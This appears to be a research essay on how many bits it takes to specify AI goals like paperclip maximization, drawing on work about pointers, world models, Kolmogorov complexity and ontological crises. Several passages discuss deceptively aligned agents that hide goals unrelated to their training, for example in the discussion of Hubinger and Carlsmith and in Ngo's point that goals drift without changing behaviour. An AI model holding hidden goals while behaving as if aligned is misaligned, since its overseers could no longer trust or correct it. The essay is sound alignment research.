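Halving the mass of each clip doubles the number, which raises the score if each clip lasts more than half as long as before. A gram of iron, about the weight of an ordinary paperclip, contains roughly 10²² atoms. If a clip one atom thick needs a thousand atoms, a gram is enough for about 10¹⁹ clips. An ordinary paperclip that lasts a billion years scores about 3 × 10¹⁶ clip-seconds, so the tiny clips score higher if each lasts more than about three thousandths of a second.

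A designer who wants ordinary paperclips could rule out tiny ones with a recipe that fixes the material, the length and thickness of the wire, and the position and angle of each bend. A dozen numbers at ten bits each come to 120 bits. The recipe would exclude most real paperclips, including plastic ones and those of other sizes, but that wouldn't matter, because the maximizer would make only clips that fit the recipe, and people would recognize those as paperclips. As with neopentane, the dangerous mistakes are those that let in something that takes fewer resources to make than the intended target.

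The recipe may still contain such mistakes. If it specifies only the outside of the wire, the agent can save steel by making hollow tubes. If it allows a few atoms to be missing, the agent will leave them out. The designer can close each gap with more bits, but only after noticing it. The recipe also assumes that the agent can read lengths, angles and materials out of its world model, so it refines the readout but doesn't replace it.

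These corrections lengthen the goal only if it has to match what people mean. One commenter on the essay points out that the phrase "maximize paperclips" is vague, but any particular AI has a specific goal. If the AI's world model already includes a procedure that scores how paperclip-like every object is, that procedure determines the borderline cases and the goal needs no extra bits for them. The result might be a universe full of things that no person would call paperclips. Someone who predicts only that the AI will fill the universe with some worthless object can therefore accept the low figure more easily than someone who predicts real paperclips.

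### Goals about things the agent never observes

An agent has to infer that a paperclip exists, even when it is in plain view. A camera records light, and the agent works out from the light that there is a piece of bent steel on the desk. Statisticians call such an inferred quantity a latent variable. John Wentworth builds on this idea in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He is mainly concerned with human values, but he locates the conceptual difficulty in pointing to a target rather than in the values themselves, so much of what he writes applies to paperclips too.

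Wentworth considers an ideal agent that maximizes expected utility, where the utility depends on latent variables such as trees, cars and other people. The agent wants these variables to have certain values in reality, not just in its estimates. But the variables belong to the agent's own model, so anyone who wants to build a machine with the same goal needs to know which features of the world, or of the machine's model, correspond to them. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Sometimes no corresponding feature exists, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy but there are no ghosts.

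Paperclips are a much easier case than ghosts. Wentworth's example of a concept with a real counterpart is "tree". Trees occur all over the Earth, and an observer can learn something about the others by examining one. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model could recognize this pattern. Paperclips form a similar pattern, since factories make them in huge numbers to a few designs. This gives some reason to expect a capable agent to have a concept close to ours. However, the pattern comes from the paperclips that exist now, so it gives little guidance about whether a clip made of a thousand atoms would count, and such cases matter most to a maximizer.

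In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski points out that a model may include a latent variable only because it improves predictions, shortens the model or makes it faster to run. His example is depression, which one model might treat as a single hidden cause and another as a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. The second model can predict everything the first does without any variable for depression. Similarly, an agent able to track pieces of steel directly might have no separate variable for paperclips, so an address alone could not pick them out.

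In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader argued that an advanced AI will understand English, so an English sentence is enough to find the right variables in its model. Wentworth answered that even if the variables exist and the AI understands the sentence, the people building it also need some way to connect those variables to what it tries to achieve. A machine trained to maximize button presses could understand a request for a power plant perfectly and still deliver a design with hidden faults, as long as the person presses the button before noticing them.

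The reader replied by describing four aliens. The first obeys any command it understands, so a precise sentence is enough. The second needs training with examples and rewards, the third needs brain surgery, and the fourth changes its values only after thousands of years of selective breeding. The reader objected that Wentworth's "pointer" would be completely different for each alien. Wentworth thought the central task in every case was to specify the intended thing and nothing else.

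The aliens also show that the conditional measure K(G|W) leaves out the machinery that turns sentences into goals. The first alien has this machinery in addition to its world model, so "maximize paperclips" is a short specification for it. The fourth alien could have exactly the same world model and understand the sentence just as well, but hearing it would not change what the alien wants. The length of a goal's specification therefore depends on what reads it as well as on W.

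### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard offers a way to give an agent a goal about the world even though it has to learn its world model from scratch. The agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history of actions and observations, where shorter programs start with a higher probability. It then computes utility from the internal states of that program. The program may be unsure which states occurred, so the agent averages over the possibilities:

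u(h) = Σ_z P(z|h,q) × u_q(h,z).

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and z is a possible history of the program's internal states. A comment on Wentworth's post reaches much the same formula by starting instead from a utility function over latent variables. Averaging any such function in this way gives a function of observations and actions alone, and the agent behaves identically with either.

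The average takes the agent's actions into account, so a picture of a diamond stops being evidence of a diamond when the agent remembers putting the picture in front of the camera. A goal about diamond can therefore be a function of AIXI's actions and observations. But writing down that function still requires a readout that finds diamond in the internal states.

Hibbard tests the idea in a simple world with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. They step through a repeating cycle of seven states, except that s has a 1 per cent chance at each step of taking the wrong value. The agent can normally observe s and v, but not r. It scores a point whenever one of its actions matches "the environment variable that is not observed". It also has a delusion box, which lets it set its own observations.

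Hibbard argues that after enough training the agent will almost certainly learn the correct model, in which the description fits only r. He then proves that an agent with this model will not use the box. To match r, the agent has to know where the world is in its cycle, and false observations would make it lose track. In a second example, the target is a variable that the agent observes directly and that takes a new random value every fourth step. An agent that keeps watching scores 0.875 on average, because it is right three times out of four and guesses the rest. With the box switched on permanently, its average falls to 0.5.

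These examples show that an agent can have a goal about something beyond its sensors without wanting to deceive itself. The pointers are also short, since two bits are enough to select one of three variables and the readout is the variable's value.

But Hibbard makes several assumptions that supply the readout missing from the diamond problem. His agent considers only networks of true-or-false variables with explicit rules for how they change, rather than arbitrary programs, so anyone can see what the variables are. The target is one of those variables, whereas the amount of diamond depends on the arrangement of an enormous number of atoms. The description also has to match exactly one variable. Hibbard acknowledges that it might match none or several, in which case the agent may fail.

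For the real world, he suggests designers could describe the target with text, images or tables of numbers. He assumes the agent will have an algorithm to match such a description to a structure in its model, but doesn't provide one. He distinguishes worlds the designer knows completely, such as chess, from worlds the designer knows partly or not at all. His method needs some prior knowledge, and he thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that will match.

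Arbital suggests two kinds of description that might work if the model is easy enough to inspect. The first describes structure. For example, carbon could be described as a thing made of six each of three kinds of smaller thing, and diamond as carbon joined to four similar things. This takes few words and needs no list of categories. The second defines diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It is also short, but it must exclude the many other causes of a picture, such as the lamp, the camera and the person who chose the picture.

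### Hard to write and long are different things

Neither Arbital nor Wentworth estimates the length of a pointer in bits. Their arguments show that nobody knows how to write a rule that finds diamond in any world model an agent might learn. K(G|W) is the length of the shortest specification given one particular world model, and that specification can exploit any peculiarity of the model. If a model with a trillion memory locations happens to store its estimate of the total amount of diamond in one of them, 40 bits are enough to identify that location, even though a programmer might search for it for years.

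The model may not contain such a total. Suppose it stores a list of atoms with their types and positions, in a known format. A program that finds every carbon atom with four carbon neighbours would fit on a page of 2,000 characters, which is 16,000 bits at eight bits a character. A more compact language would shorten it. The readout would be hundreds of times longer than the address, though still tiny compared with the model. For the program with the simulated civilization, nobody can give a useful upper limit.

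A commenter on Arbital's entry argues that the difficulty comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people try to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which the commenter considers a dead end even for diamond. If a system learned from experience what words refer to, nobody would have to match nouns to parts of its model by hand. The commenter still thinks that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but finds this a strange way to describe it.

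The objection matters for trained networks because nobody writes the network's goal in advance. Training adjusts the goal and the world model together and can use whatever format the model has. It could find a 40-bit connection between them that no programmer would discover. But it could equally settle on a connection that works for ordinary paperclips and also gives a high score to something easier to make. Experiments can test for this by having an optimizer search for whatever a learned concept scores highest.

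## How the count depends on what the world model contains

The 39-bit estimate and the objections to it assume different world models. The estimate assumes a model with a list of concepts and a way to count their instances, while the AIXI example allows any program that predicts well. We can see how much this matters by dividing "maximize paperclips" into four parts. An address or a definition picks out paperclips. A readout counts them in a given state of the model. An adding-up rule combines the counts across places and times into one score and ranks higher scores as better. A scope sets which places and times are included, and takes no bits if the goal has no limit in place or time.

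The adding-up rule takes about the same number of bits in every model. At five bits per operation, "add over places", "add over times" and "prefer the larger total" take 15 bits in total. This count and the others below for this goal are illustrative, because nobody has written the goal out for a real world model. The number of bits needed for the address or definition and for the readout varies much more between models.

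### A model that lists its categories

Yudkowsky imagines a world model that would support the low estimate. Its language describes objects, their causes and categories of similar things, and the designers understand the language well enough to find the list of categories. The hope is that the simplest accurate description of the world in this language would already include diamond as a natural category. Yudkowsky gives that category a made-up number, #803,844, which takes 20 bits to write in binary.

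Suppose paperclips are on the same list. Their address takes 20 bits. Because the format is known, the readout is a single five-bit operation, "count the members". The adding-up rule takes 15 bits and scope takes none, so the goal takes 40 bits in total, one more than the earlier estimate because this list is longer than Webster's dictionary.

The total stays small even if the model has a very long list of concepts. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^50 of them, about a million billion, and notes that each could have its own 50-bit string. The paperclip goal would then take 70 bits.

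Carlsmith also considers a database that stores simpler concepts nearer the front. In his example, "pleasure" is the 15th entry, while "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, is number 125,355. The standard code for whole numbers takes about 9 bits for the first and 26 for the second. But he points out that we would need a reason to think that a concept that is simple to store is also simple to look up. If all the addresses have the same length, "maximize hydrogen", "maximize paperclips" and "maximize honesty" all take 40 bits, provided that the model can count instances of each.

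### A model that contains only basic physics

Another model might store only the laws of physics and the arrangement of atoms, and work out everything else when needed. It has no entry for paperclips or diamond, so the goal has to include a definition of its target. The length of that definition depends on how far the target is from what the model contains.

Suppose the model represents each atom by the number of its element, together with a list of the atoms bonded to it. Yudkowsky uses a format like this as a deliberately unrealistic example, in which carbon atoms are objects of type 6. An atom a then counts as diamond if

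type(a) = 6, and exactly four atoms b bonded to a have type(b) = 6.

Written as a program, this definition needs twelve symbols for operations and variables, plus three numbers. At five bits per symbol and seven per number (enough for all 118 known elements), it takes 81 bits. This is far less than a page of ordinary program text because the language has single symbols for "type" and "bonded to". The definition of hydrogen, type(a) = 1, takes only 22 bits.

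Paperclips are much further from anything in a physics-only model. Specifying the goal takes the 120-bit recipe for an ordinary paperclip, a definition of a solid piece of steel, and procedures for finding where one piece ends and another begins, tracing the middle of the wire and measuring its bends. Suppose this takes 200 symbols, or 1,000 bits.

| Goal and world model | Address or definition | Readout | Adding-up rule | Scope | Total bits (illustrative) |
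|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, in a model that lists its categories | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Hydrogen, in a physics-only model | 22 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 42 |
| Diamond, in a physics-only model | 81 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 101 |
| Paperclips, in a physics-only model | 1,120 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 1,140 |

The figure of 1,120 is the least certain. The other two physics-only goals would also be longer if the model started from quantum fields, because they would then have to define atoms and bonds.

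The goal could refer to the concept of a paperclip held by the people who built the machine, instead of defining paperclips directly. A model that predicts the machine's sensor readings must represent where the sensors are, so a rule could start there and trace the machine's history back to its makers. Let R be the number of bits needed for a rule that can locate the makers and extract any concept from their brains or books. With 20 bits to choose the concept and 20 for the readout and adding-up rule, the goal takes R + 40 bits. This is shorter than the definition from atoms if R is below 1,100.

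Nobody knows how large R is. The rule has to decode a brain, which may be as hard as decoding an unfamiliar world model. It might also need an enormous amount of computation, which description length doesn't measure. The same rule would find every other human concept, so a goal about honesty would also take about R + 40 bits. If this search is the shortest way to specify paperclips, specifying them doesn't take many fewer bits than specifying much more complicated human concepts.

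### Whether the shortest agent has the concept

The 40-bit figure excludes the bits needed to specify the concept of a paperclip, because the world model already includes them. This doesn't matter when comparing agents that all need the concept for other reasons, but it can matter a lot when comparing whole agents that don't.

Let W₀ be the physics-only model. The counts below exclude the optimization procedure, which all the agents share. An agent that defines paperclips inside its goal takes K(W₀) + 1,140 bits. An agent that stores the definition in its world model can refer to it with a 40-bit goal, but the whole agent takes K(W₀) + 1,120 + 40 bits, 20 more than the first agent. An agent that maximizes hydrogen takes only K(W₀) + 42 bits. If training always finds the shortest agent that succeeds, and success doesn't require a stored concept of paperclips, then training would select the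 hydrogen agent over either paperclip agent, because it is about 1,100 bits shorter.

Robert Kirk attributes a similar view to Hubinger. After a long exchange of comments about whether an agent could refer briefly to what its designers want, Kirk reported that he had talked with Hubinger and now agreed with him. On Kirk's account, if training selects only for simplicity, the world model will probably be very simple, possibly just a model of physics, and the optimization procedure will work out everything else while the agent runs.

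Hubinger's own talk partly supports this account. He says that an agent's understanding of what its designers want can be in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs, without being in its weights, the parameters it stores. But he never describes the world model as containing only physics. His examples of the simplest long-term goals are paperclips, stamps and gold coins, none of which is basic to physics. He also expects the simplest target to be something already in the model's ontology, "more about humans, or something". That remark concerns a training process whose outcome depends on the path it takes, so it doesn't contradict Kirk's account. The physics-only view comes from Kirk's summary of a private conversation, and he presents it as a possibility.

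A physics-only world model would help Hubinger's argument about deception. Kirk had objected that an agent could refer to the designers' wishes as briefly as to any other target. With a physics-only model, that reference has to be built from atoms or found by a search, so it could be long. A reference to paperclips could be long for the same reason, but Hubinger's argument only requires that some long-term goal have a short description, and a goal about hydrogen would have one.

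Carlsmith uses "maximize hydrogen" to show where such an argument leads. Suppose this is the simplest long-term goal for an agent with a fully detailed world model, and that training selects very strongly for simple goals, whatever path it takes. We should then expect agents that want hydrogen even if their training was entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that the path training takes can be ignored. He also notes that most stories about deceptive agents give them goals more closely connected to their training, such as getting gold things for all time. He doesn't claim that hydrogen really is the simplest target, even for a model based on physics.

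Limited computing power is again a reason to expect the world model to contain more than physics. Hubinger notes that machine learning usually puts a hard cap on computation, because the size of a network determines how long it can run. Such a network needs shortcuts, and a stored concept of paperclips is a useful one if its tasks involve them. The low estimate therefore depends on training favouring fast programs to some extent. The more training favours short programs over fast ones, the less reason there is to expect a concept of paperclips that the goal can refer to in few bits.

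### A predictor that nobody can read

If the world model is a program in an unknown format, like AIXI's hypotheses, the adding-up rule still takes only 15 bits, but the readout may have no short description. Even if we numbered each part of the program, we couldn't tell from a part's number what it represents.

The world model can also change which goals take fewer bits to specify. A program that has learned to predict the pictures from cameras in a stationery warehouse may keep something close to a count of paperclips and have nothing that corresponds to single atoms. A readout for paperclips could then be shorter than one for hydrogen. We have reason to expect physical patterns to take the fewest bits only in a model built from physics.

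If the agent's world model is an unreadable program, one general solution is to include a second, readable world model in the goal. The goal would use the second model to estimate the number of paperclips from the agent's actions and observations, and ignore the inside of the first. Averaging over the possible states of the world, as in Hibbard's formula, then gives a score for each plan. This gives an upper bound on the length of the goal, but the bound includes the length of a whole world model. The goal would have to specify the concept of a paperclip and everything else needed to predict where paperclips will be.

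Yudkowsky suggests avoiding the problem by restricting the form of the world model. He considers, for example, a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with explicit rules for how each one affects the others from one moment to the next. Such networks can represent any machine with a limited memory, so they can still model very complicated worlds. Because the causes of each variable are explicit, a goal can refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond", which has no clear meaning in an arbitrary program.

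The restriction might not be enough, because the network that predicts best could simulate another program. Its variables would then describe that program's memory. If the goal were defined by the cause of the picture, that cause would be a memory location, and the agent would still need a readout for whatever the location represents.

### The room and the lightcone again

The choice of world model also affects Ngo's comparison of a goal limited to "this room" with one limited to "our lightcone". If both are categories on the list, each takes 20 bits for the address and five for the operation "inside". The lightcone's sharper boundary doesn't shorten its address. Its only advantage is that the goal can usually leave it out.

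In a physics-only model, the lightcone takes fewer bits to specify than a room. The model already contains the speed of light, and it has to represent where and when the machine is. A test for whether light from the machine could reach a given place and time might need five more symbols, or 25 bits. The model has no concept of a room, just as it has none of a paperclip. The goal would have to define walls, doors and openings in terms of atoms, or specify how to find out what people mean by a room, and either could take hundreds of bits.

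But a modest limit can be defined without referring to a room, for example by counting only paperclips within ten metres of the machine. Ten metres is about 10¹¹ atomic diameters. The exponent takes about 8 bits, the instruction to raise ten to that power takes five, and comparing this length with the distance to the machine takes four more symbols. The limit takes 33 bits in total, only slightly more than the lightcone test. The physics-only model therefore supports Ngo's point about limits that depend on human customs, but it gives little reason to think that small physical limits take many more bits to specify than large ones.

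If the predictor is unreadable, both limits need a readout because positions inside the program have no agreed meaning. Leaving out the lightcone then saves much more than 25 bits.

### A language with a symbol for "paperclip"

Even with a fixed world model, the length of a goal's description depends on the language used. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a simple way to give any chosen string a short description, by changing an existing language so that one very short program runs a particular long program. In a physics-only model, the long program could be the 1,120-bit definition of a paperclip and the short one a five-bit symbol. We could even make "maximize paperclips" a single symbol.

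This works for any target. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for every sequence there is some machine on which that sequence has minimal complexity. Adding a five-bit symbol for paperclips also hardly affects the rest of the language. By the Kraft inequality, the symbol takes up 1/32 of the available code space. Fitting all the other codes into the remaining 31/32 lengthens them by an average of log₂(32/31), or about a twentieth of a bit. It would therefore be hard to detect the special symbol from the description lengths of other goals alone.

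The invariance theorem does little to limit how much the count can vary here, because its additive constant, the length of a translator between description languages, can be far more than 40 bits. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and can greatly affect the complexity of short strings. *LT^2C^2* calls this a fundamental problem for the short sequences it studies.

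In *The Limits of Mathematics*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin worked out some actual constants for a small dialect of LISP. He showed that the complexity of a pair of objects is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus 56 bits. The 56 bits used to combine a goal with a world model in this way could exceed the bits needed for the goal itself. One of his programs reads a string in which every bit is written twice, and stops when it reaches a pair of bits that differ. The program takes 140 bits, not counting the doubled string.

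In an alternative version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, the dialect is slightly different and the same program needs four more brackets. At seven bits a character, these raise the 140 bits to 168. The 28 extra bits are more than it takes to pick out paperclips from a list of a million concepts. A third constant, for a program that reads the length of the string first, goes up from 441 to 525. These increases show how easily the details of a language can add a few dozen bits. However, the figures are the lengths of particular programs Chaitin wrote, so they are only upper bounds, and they don't measure how many bits it takes to translate one dialect into the other.

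According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Andrey Kolmogorov supposed that estimates from different reasonable languages would "converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". But an uncertainty of a few hundred bits is several times larger than the low estimate for the paperclip goal.

### Which comparisons survive

Suppose it takes c₁ bits to translate from one language to another and c₂ bits to translate back. Switching from the first language to the second can lengthen a goal's description by at most c₁ bits and shorten it by at most c₂, so the gap between two goals' lengths can change by at most c₁ + c₂ bits. If the gap is larger than this, the same goal is shorter in both languages.

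If Kolmogorov's "hundreds of bits" means 300 in each direction, a gap must be more than 600 bits to guarantee that changing languages can't reverse it. In the physics-only model, such a change could easily reverse the 59-bit gap between hydrogen and diamond. The gap of about 1,100 bits between hydrogen and paperclips would not be reversed, if the guess behind it is roughly right. A language with a special symbol for "paperclip" could still reverse it, but only because its translator must contain the definition of a paperclip, which makes the constant larger than 600.

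One way to exclude such languages is to count the bits needed to define their special symbols. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* says that a fair compression method should count the instructions for decompressing a string along with the compressed string. By this standard, a one-symbol goal has to include the definition of its symbol, which adds back the 1,120 bits. But the definition has to be written in some starting language, and counting its bits doesn't show that the starting language is neutral.

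Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, treats a statement as a set of facts drawn from a vocabulary, and measures its complexity by the number of facts in the shortest equivalent statement. If the vocabulary includes every possible fact, then any statement, however long, can be replaced by a single fact that is true in exactly the same states of the world. Every statement then has a complexity of one, and Bennett concludes that complexity is an illusion created by the choice of vocabulary.

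The opposite view, which Carlsmith calls "simplicity realism", holds that simplicity is objective and that different measures all track it imperfectly. He thinks it may have some merit, since his impression is that different measures often give similar results, but he doesn't want to assume it.

We can compare goals within a particular agent even if neither view is right. An agent has a limited vocabulary, and the process that produced the agent determines what is in it. Bennett argues that if this process favours versatility, as natural selection does, then efficiency requires the short forms to go to "weak" constraints, which rule out the least. We would expect such an agent to have short codes for concepts that help with many different tasks. Carlsmith suggests that "threat" seems simple to people and "hydrogen" doesn't because threats mattered far more in the environment where humans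 evolved. By the same reasoning, an agent trained to run a stationery business might have a very short code for paperclips, while one trained to design fusion reactors would be more likely to have one for hydrogen.

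## What happens to the pointer when the agent's concepts change

K(G|W) is the number of bits needed to specify a goal given one world model, but an agent that learns will sometimes replace its model. Diamond might be category 803,844 in one version and category 823,034 in the next, where the old number belongs to something else. Or the next version might have no category for diamond. A goal that relies on the old number then points to the wrong thing or to nothing. According to *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024), even a simple paperclip maximizer needs a way of identifying paperclips that still works after such changes, and we know very little about what that would involve.

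De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The goal refers to states or objects in the agent's old ontology, so it may have no clear meaning in the new one, and the agent can't plan until that meaning is settled. In one of his examples, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, which a quantum ontology may not include. Agents that value only their own sense data, as AIXI does, avoid the crisis because the possible sequences of sense data stay the same, but de Blanc wants agents to have goals about the world itself.

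### An agent that believes only in atoms

Yudkowsky's example in Arbital is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms, as physicists pictured them around 1900. Classical physics fails even for familiar things (for example, it implies that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths), so Yudkowsky lets the programmers patch the rules until they reproduce everything observed so far. Each simulated universe contains one enormously powerful computer that runs the agent, and the agent can convert simulated photons striking its webcam into predicted webcam data.

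This agent can count the diamond directly in every universe that fits its observations, and it takes the action with the highest expected count over some finite period.

Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so experiments eventually give results that the patched rules don't predict. The agent can't give up its belief in classical atoms, because it has no other hypotheses. The simplest explanation left is that the universe contains a gigantic computer made of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. Diamond in our universe doesn't count, because the agent thinks it is only simulated. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

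When the agent's concepts change, the number of bits in the goal stays the same. Its definition still matches every carbon atom with four carbon neighbours in the agent's model, but those atoms no longer correspond to what we call carbon atoms.

Letting the agent believe in quantum physics would not be enough to fix this. Suppose it gives probability p to atomic universes and 1 − p to quantum ones. Its utility function finds no carbon atoms of the old kind in the quantum universes, so it gives all of them the same score, c. The expected utility of an action a is then

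p × E(diamond | atomic universe, a) + (1 − p) × c.

The second term is the same for every action, so the agent ranks its actions by the first term alone, even if p is one in a billion. As Yudkowsky puts it, an agent that rules out universes made of quarks behaves just like one that doesn't care what happens in them.

Starting from quantum fields instead might not solve the problem, because people have known about them for less than a century and something else may underlie them. Yudkowsky also expects the problem to arise long before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would need what he calls a multi-level map, which represents an aeroplane by its wings for aerodynamics and by its atoms only for chemistry. Such an agent could at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamond, and its goal would then have to work with the new representation. According to Arbital, nobody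 has proposed a way to do probability theory with multi-level maps, even with unlimited computing power.

### Rebinding the goal

When the atomic agent learns nuclear physics, common sense suggests it should decide that a carbon atom was really a nucleus with six protons all along, and count those nuclei instead. Yudkowsky calls the problem of redefining the goal in this way utility rebinding, and says that nobody has a candidate formula that would produce the common-sense result in general.

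The rewritten definition can be short. The atomic definition of diamond took 81 bits in an illustrative language with five bits per symbol. Replacing "type" with "count protons in" in both places adds four symbols, or 20 bits, if the new model still has a symbol for "bonded". A person who knows both theories could write this in a minute, but nobody has a rule that would find this replacement and reject others of about the same length.

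Even a person who knows both theories has to make some choices. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight, which makes carbon-14 heavier without changing the chemical bonds it forms. A definition written by someone who had never heard of neutrons doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. Including it adds no bits, because the definition can ignore neutrons, but excluding it takes an extra condition, "and count neutrons in a = 6", which is six symbols and a number, or 37 bits.

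Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon would make little difference to a diamond maximizer. Carbon-14 uses more mass per atom, and half of it decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so the agent would prefer ordinary carbon anyway. Yudkowsky uses the example because similar choices can matter a great deal. Any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities implies an answer to whether chimpanzees are people, and we may need all our moral views to judge whether that answer is right. He suggests treating such edge cases separately from the formal problem of how to redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind.

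Designers could store a structural description of the target and search the model for a match after each update. Arbital, for example, describes carbon as six each of three kinds of smaller thing. Such a description takes more bits than an address, and it works only if the designers can guess how the new model will represent carbon. It can also settle an edge case by accident. Carbon-14 has six protons and six electrons but eight neutrons, so on a strict reading Arbital's description excludes it.

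The agent could ask its programmers about unclear cases, but first it has to identify the programmers. If it defines them as things made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem identifying them as it has interpreting its goal.

The commenter who considers the diamond example misleading also doubts that rebinding needs a special method. The agent could relearn what a "programmer" is under a new physical theory by the same process it used the first time. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would change automatically with its beliefs about physics. This is a good reply when evidence can settle the question and the goal depends on the learned meaning of a word rather than on a fixed address. But no observation can settle whether a diamond maximizer should care about carbon-14.

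### De Blanc's map between models

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that these difficulties are a family of problems, some much harder than others. One large group concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides the world. De Blanc offers a formal method for a narrow class of models, in which the new model may have more states than the old one.

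His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts and the model moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The new state then produces an observation. In the old model, each action has a matrix T₀ that gives the probabilities of the moves, and a single matrix A₀ gives the probabilities of the observations. T₁ and A₁ do the same for the new model.

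De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each new state s a probability distribution over old states r. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r|s) × U₀(r).

The map should depend only on the structure of the models, whatever labels their states have. If the models are nearly the same, it should match their states almost one to one. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one, ψ, from old states to new ones. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give roughly what the new model predicts. In matrix form,

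ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ for every action, and A₀φ ≈ A₁.

The same should hold with the two models swapped. A program adjusts φ and ψ to make the total error small, where the error is a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should now stand at the new right end or, less plausibly, one step short of it.

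The program found several solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs.

| Cell in the new corridor | Cell in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor therefore has a utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, which matches his first intuition.

The right end is an easy target because the agent can see when it is there. If its goal had instead been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the second cell of the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.503. The old goal didn't assign a utility to a middle cell, since a corridor of four cells doesn't have one. The method fills this gap by comparing how the cells behave, which may not be what the designer cares about.

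De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle cell is recovered with a probability of only 0.276 and usually becomes one of its neighbours. Some loss is unavoidable because the round trip maps five states to four and back.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open how to handle new sensors, continuous quantities or time steps of different lengths. He imagines that programmers would assign utilities in one model they understand, and a procedure would translate them into a family of other models before anyone turned the agent on. This would help the atomic agent only if the family included a model close to quantum physics.

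### Whether better models make goals simpler

De Blanc's agent tries to keep its goal as close as possible to the original. Ngo argues that a more intelligent agent's goals may instead drift towards goals with short descriptions in its new ontology. He thinks of intelligence as the ability to discover and use patterns. An agent that finds a pattern can store the pattern and the exceptions instead of every detail, so its representations become more compressed as it gets more intelligent. Goals are representations too, so they should also become simpler. Ngo also argues that the shortest goals add up many small parts over a broad scope. He concludes from these two arguments that the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs might converge on something like squiggle maximization.

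Training might not prevent this, since a deceptively aligned AI would behave the same way with many different goals. Any pressure towards simple representations could then change its goal without changing its behavior.

The commenter sunwillrise replies that only the representation of the goal shrinks. Suppose an AI's goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. If it later learns the concept of an even number, it can represent its goal as "choose an even number" and still accept the same numbers. Specifying an arbitrary set of numbers from 1 to 10 takes ten bits, one for each number, while picking "even" from a list of 32 properties takes five.

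If the AI then discovers that the numbers go up to 20, "even" includes 12 but the original list doesn't. The two descriptions agreed on every number the AI knew about, so the old goal doesn't determine which one should apply to the new numbers. Switching to the shorter description can therefore change what the AI does later, even if it changes nothing at first.

Ngo responds with the example of someone who thinks the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. To represent this goal faithfully after learning that the earth is round, the person would have to imagine a world where physics is wrong, the photographs from space are fakes and a huge conspiracy runs the government. Adopting a similar goal, such as going into space, reaching the poles or extending the frontiers of exploration, would be much simpler. Ngo thinks the forces that simplify an agent's ontology also favour replacing goals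 in this way.

Sunwillrise accepts that several old goals may turn into one new goal, but still expects that translating the new goal back would give almost exactly the old one. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if eight old goals all become "go into space", translating back gives all eight, and specifying which one the agent had would take three more bits.

Paperclips are more like Ngo's other example, air, because both still exist after the agent's concepts change. Someone who thought of air as a basic substance learns that it is about 78 per cent nitrogen, 21 per cent oxygen and 0.93 per cent argon. A goal about air then needs rules for whether a mixture still counts as air if its proportions are slightly different, or if its pressure or temperature is unusual. Ngo suggests that the agent might switch to the simpler concept of a gas, until a later ontology makes that messy too.

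As a rough estimate, suppose each element takes seven bits and each percentage takes ten. With ten symbols to combine them, the definition of air takes 101 bits and has no rule for edge cases. "Gas" might be a 20-bit category. But if the new model also keeps "air" as a category, as most people do after learning chemistry, the old goal takes only 20 bits too, and the agent gains nothing by switching to "gas".

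Ngo and his critics may also be measuring different things. One commenter notes that the function that recognizes a dog in an image can be very complicated, even if its output is a single feature. Ngo answers that he counts "fur", "mouth" and "nose" as part of the representation of a dog, because the agent needs them to use the concept. On that measure, a molecular pattern is simpler than a paperclip. But pointers to the two can be equally long, so pressure to shorten K(G|W) alone gives an agent little reason to move from paperclips to squiggles.

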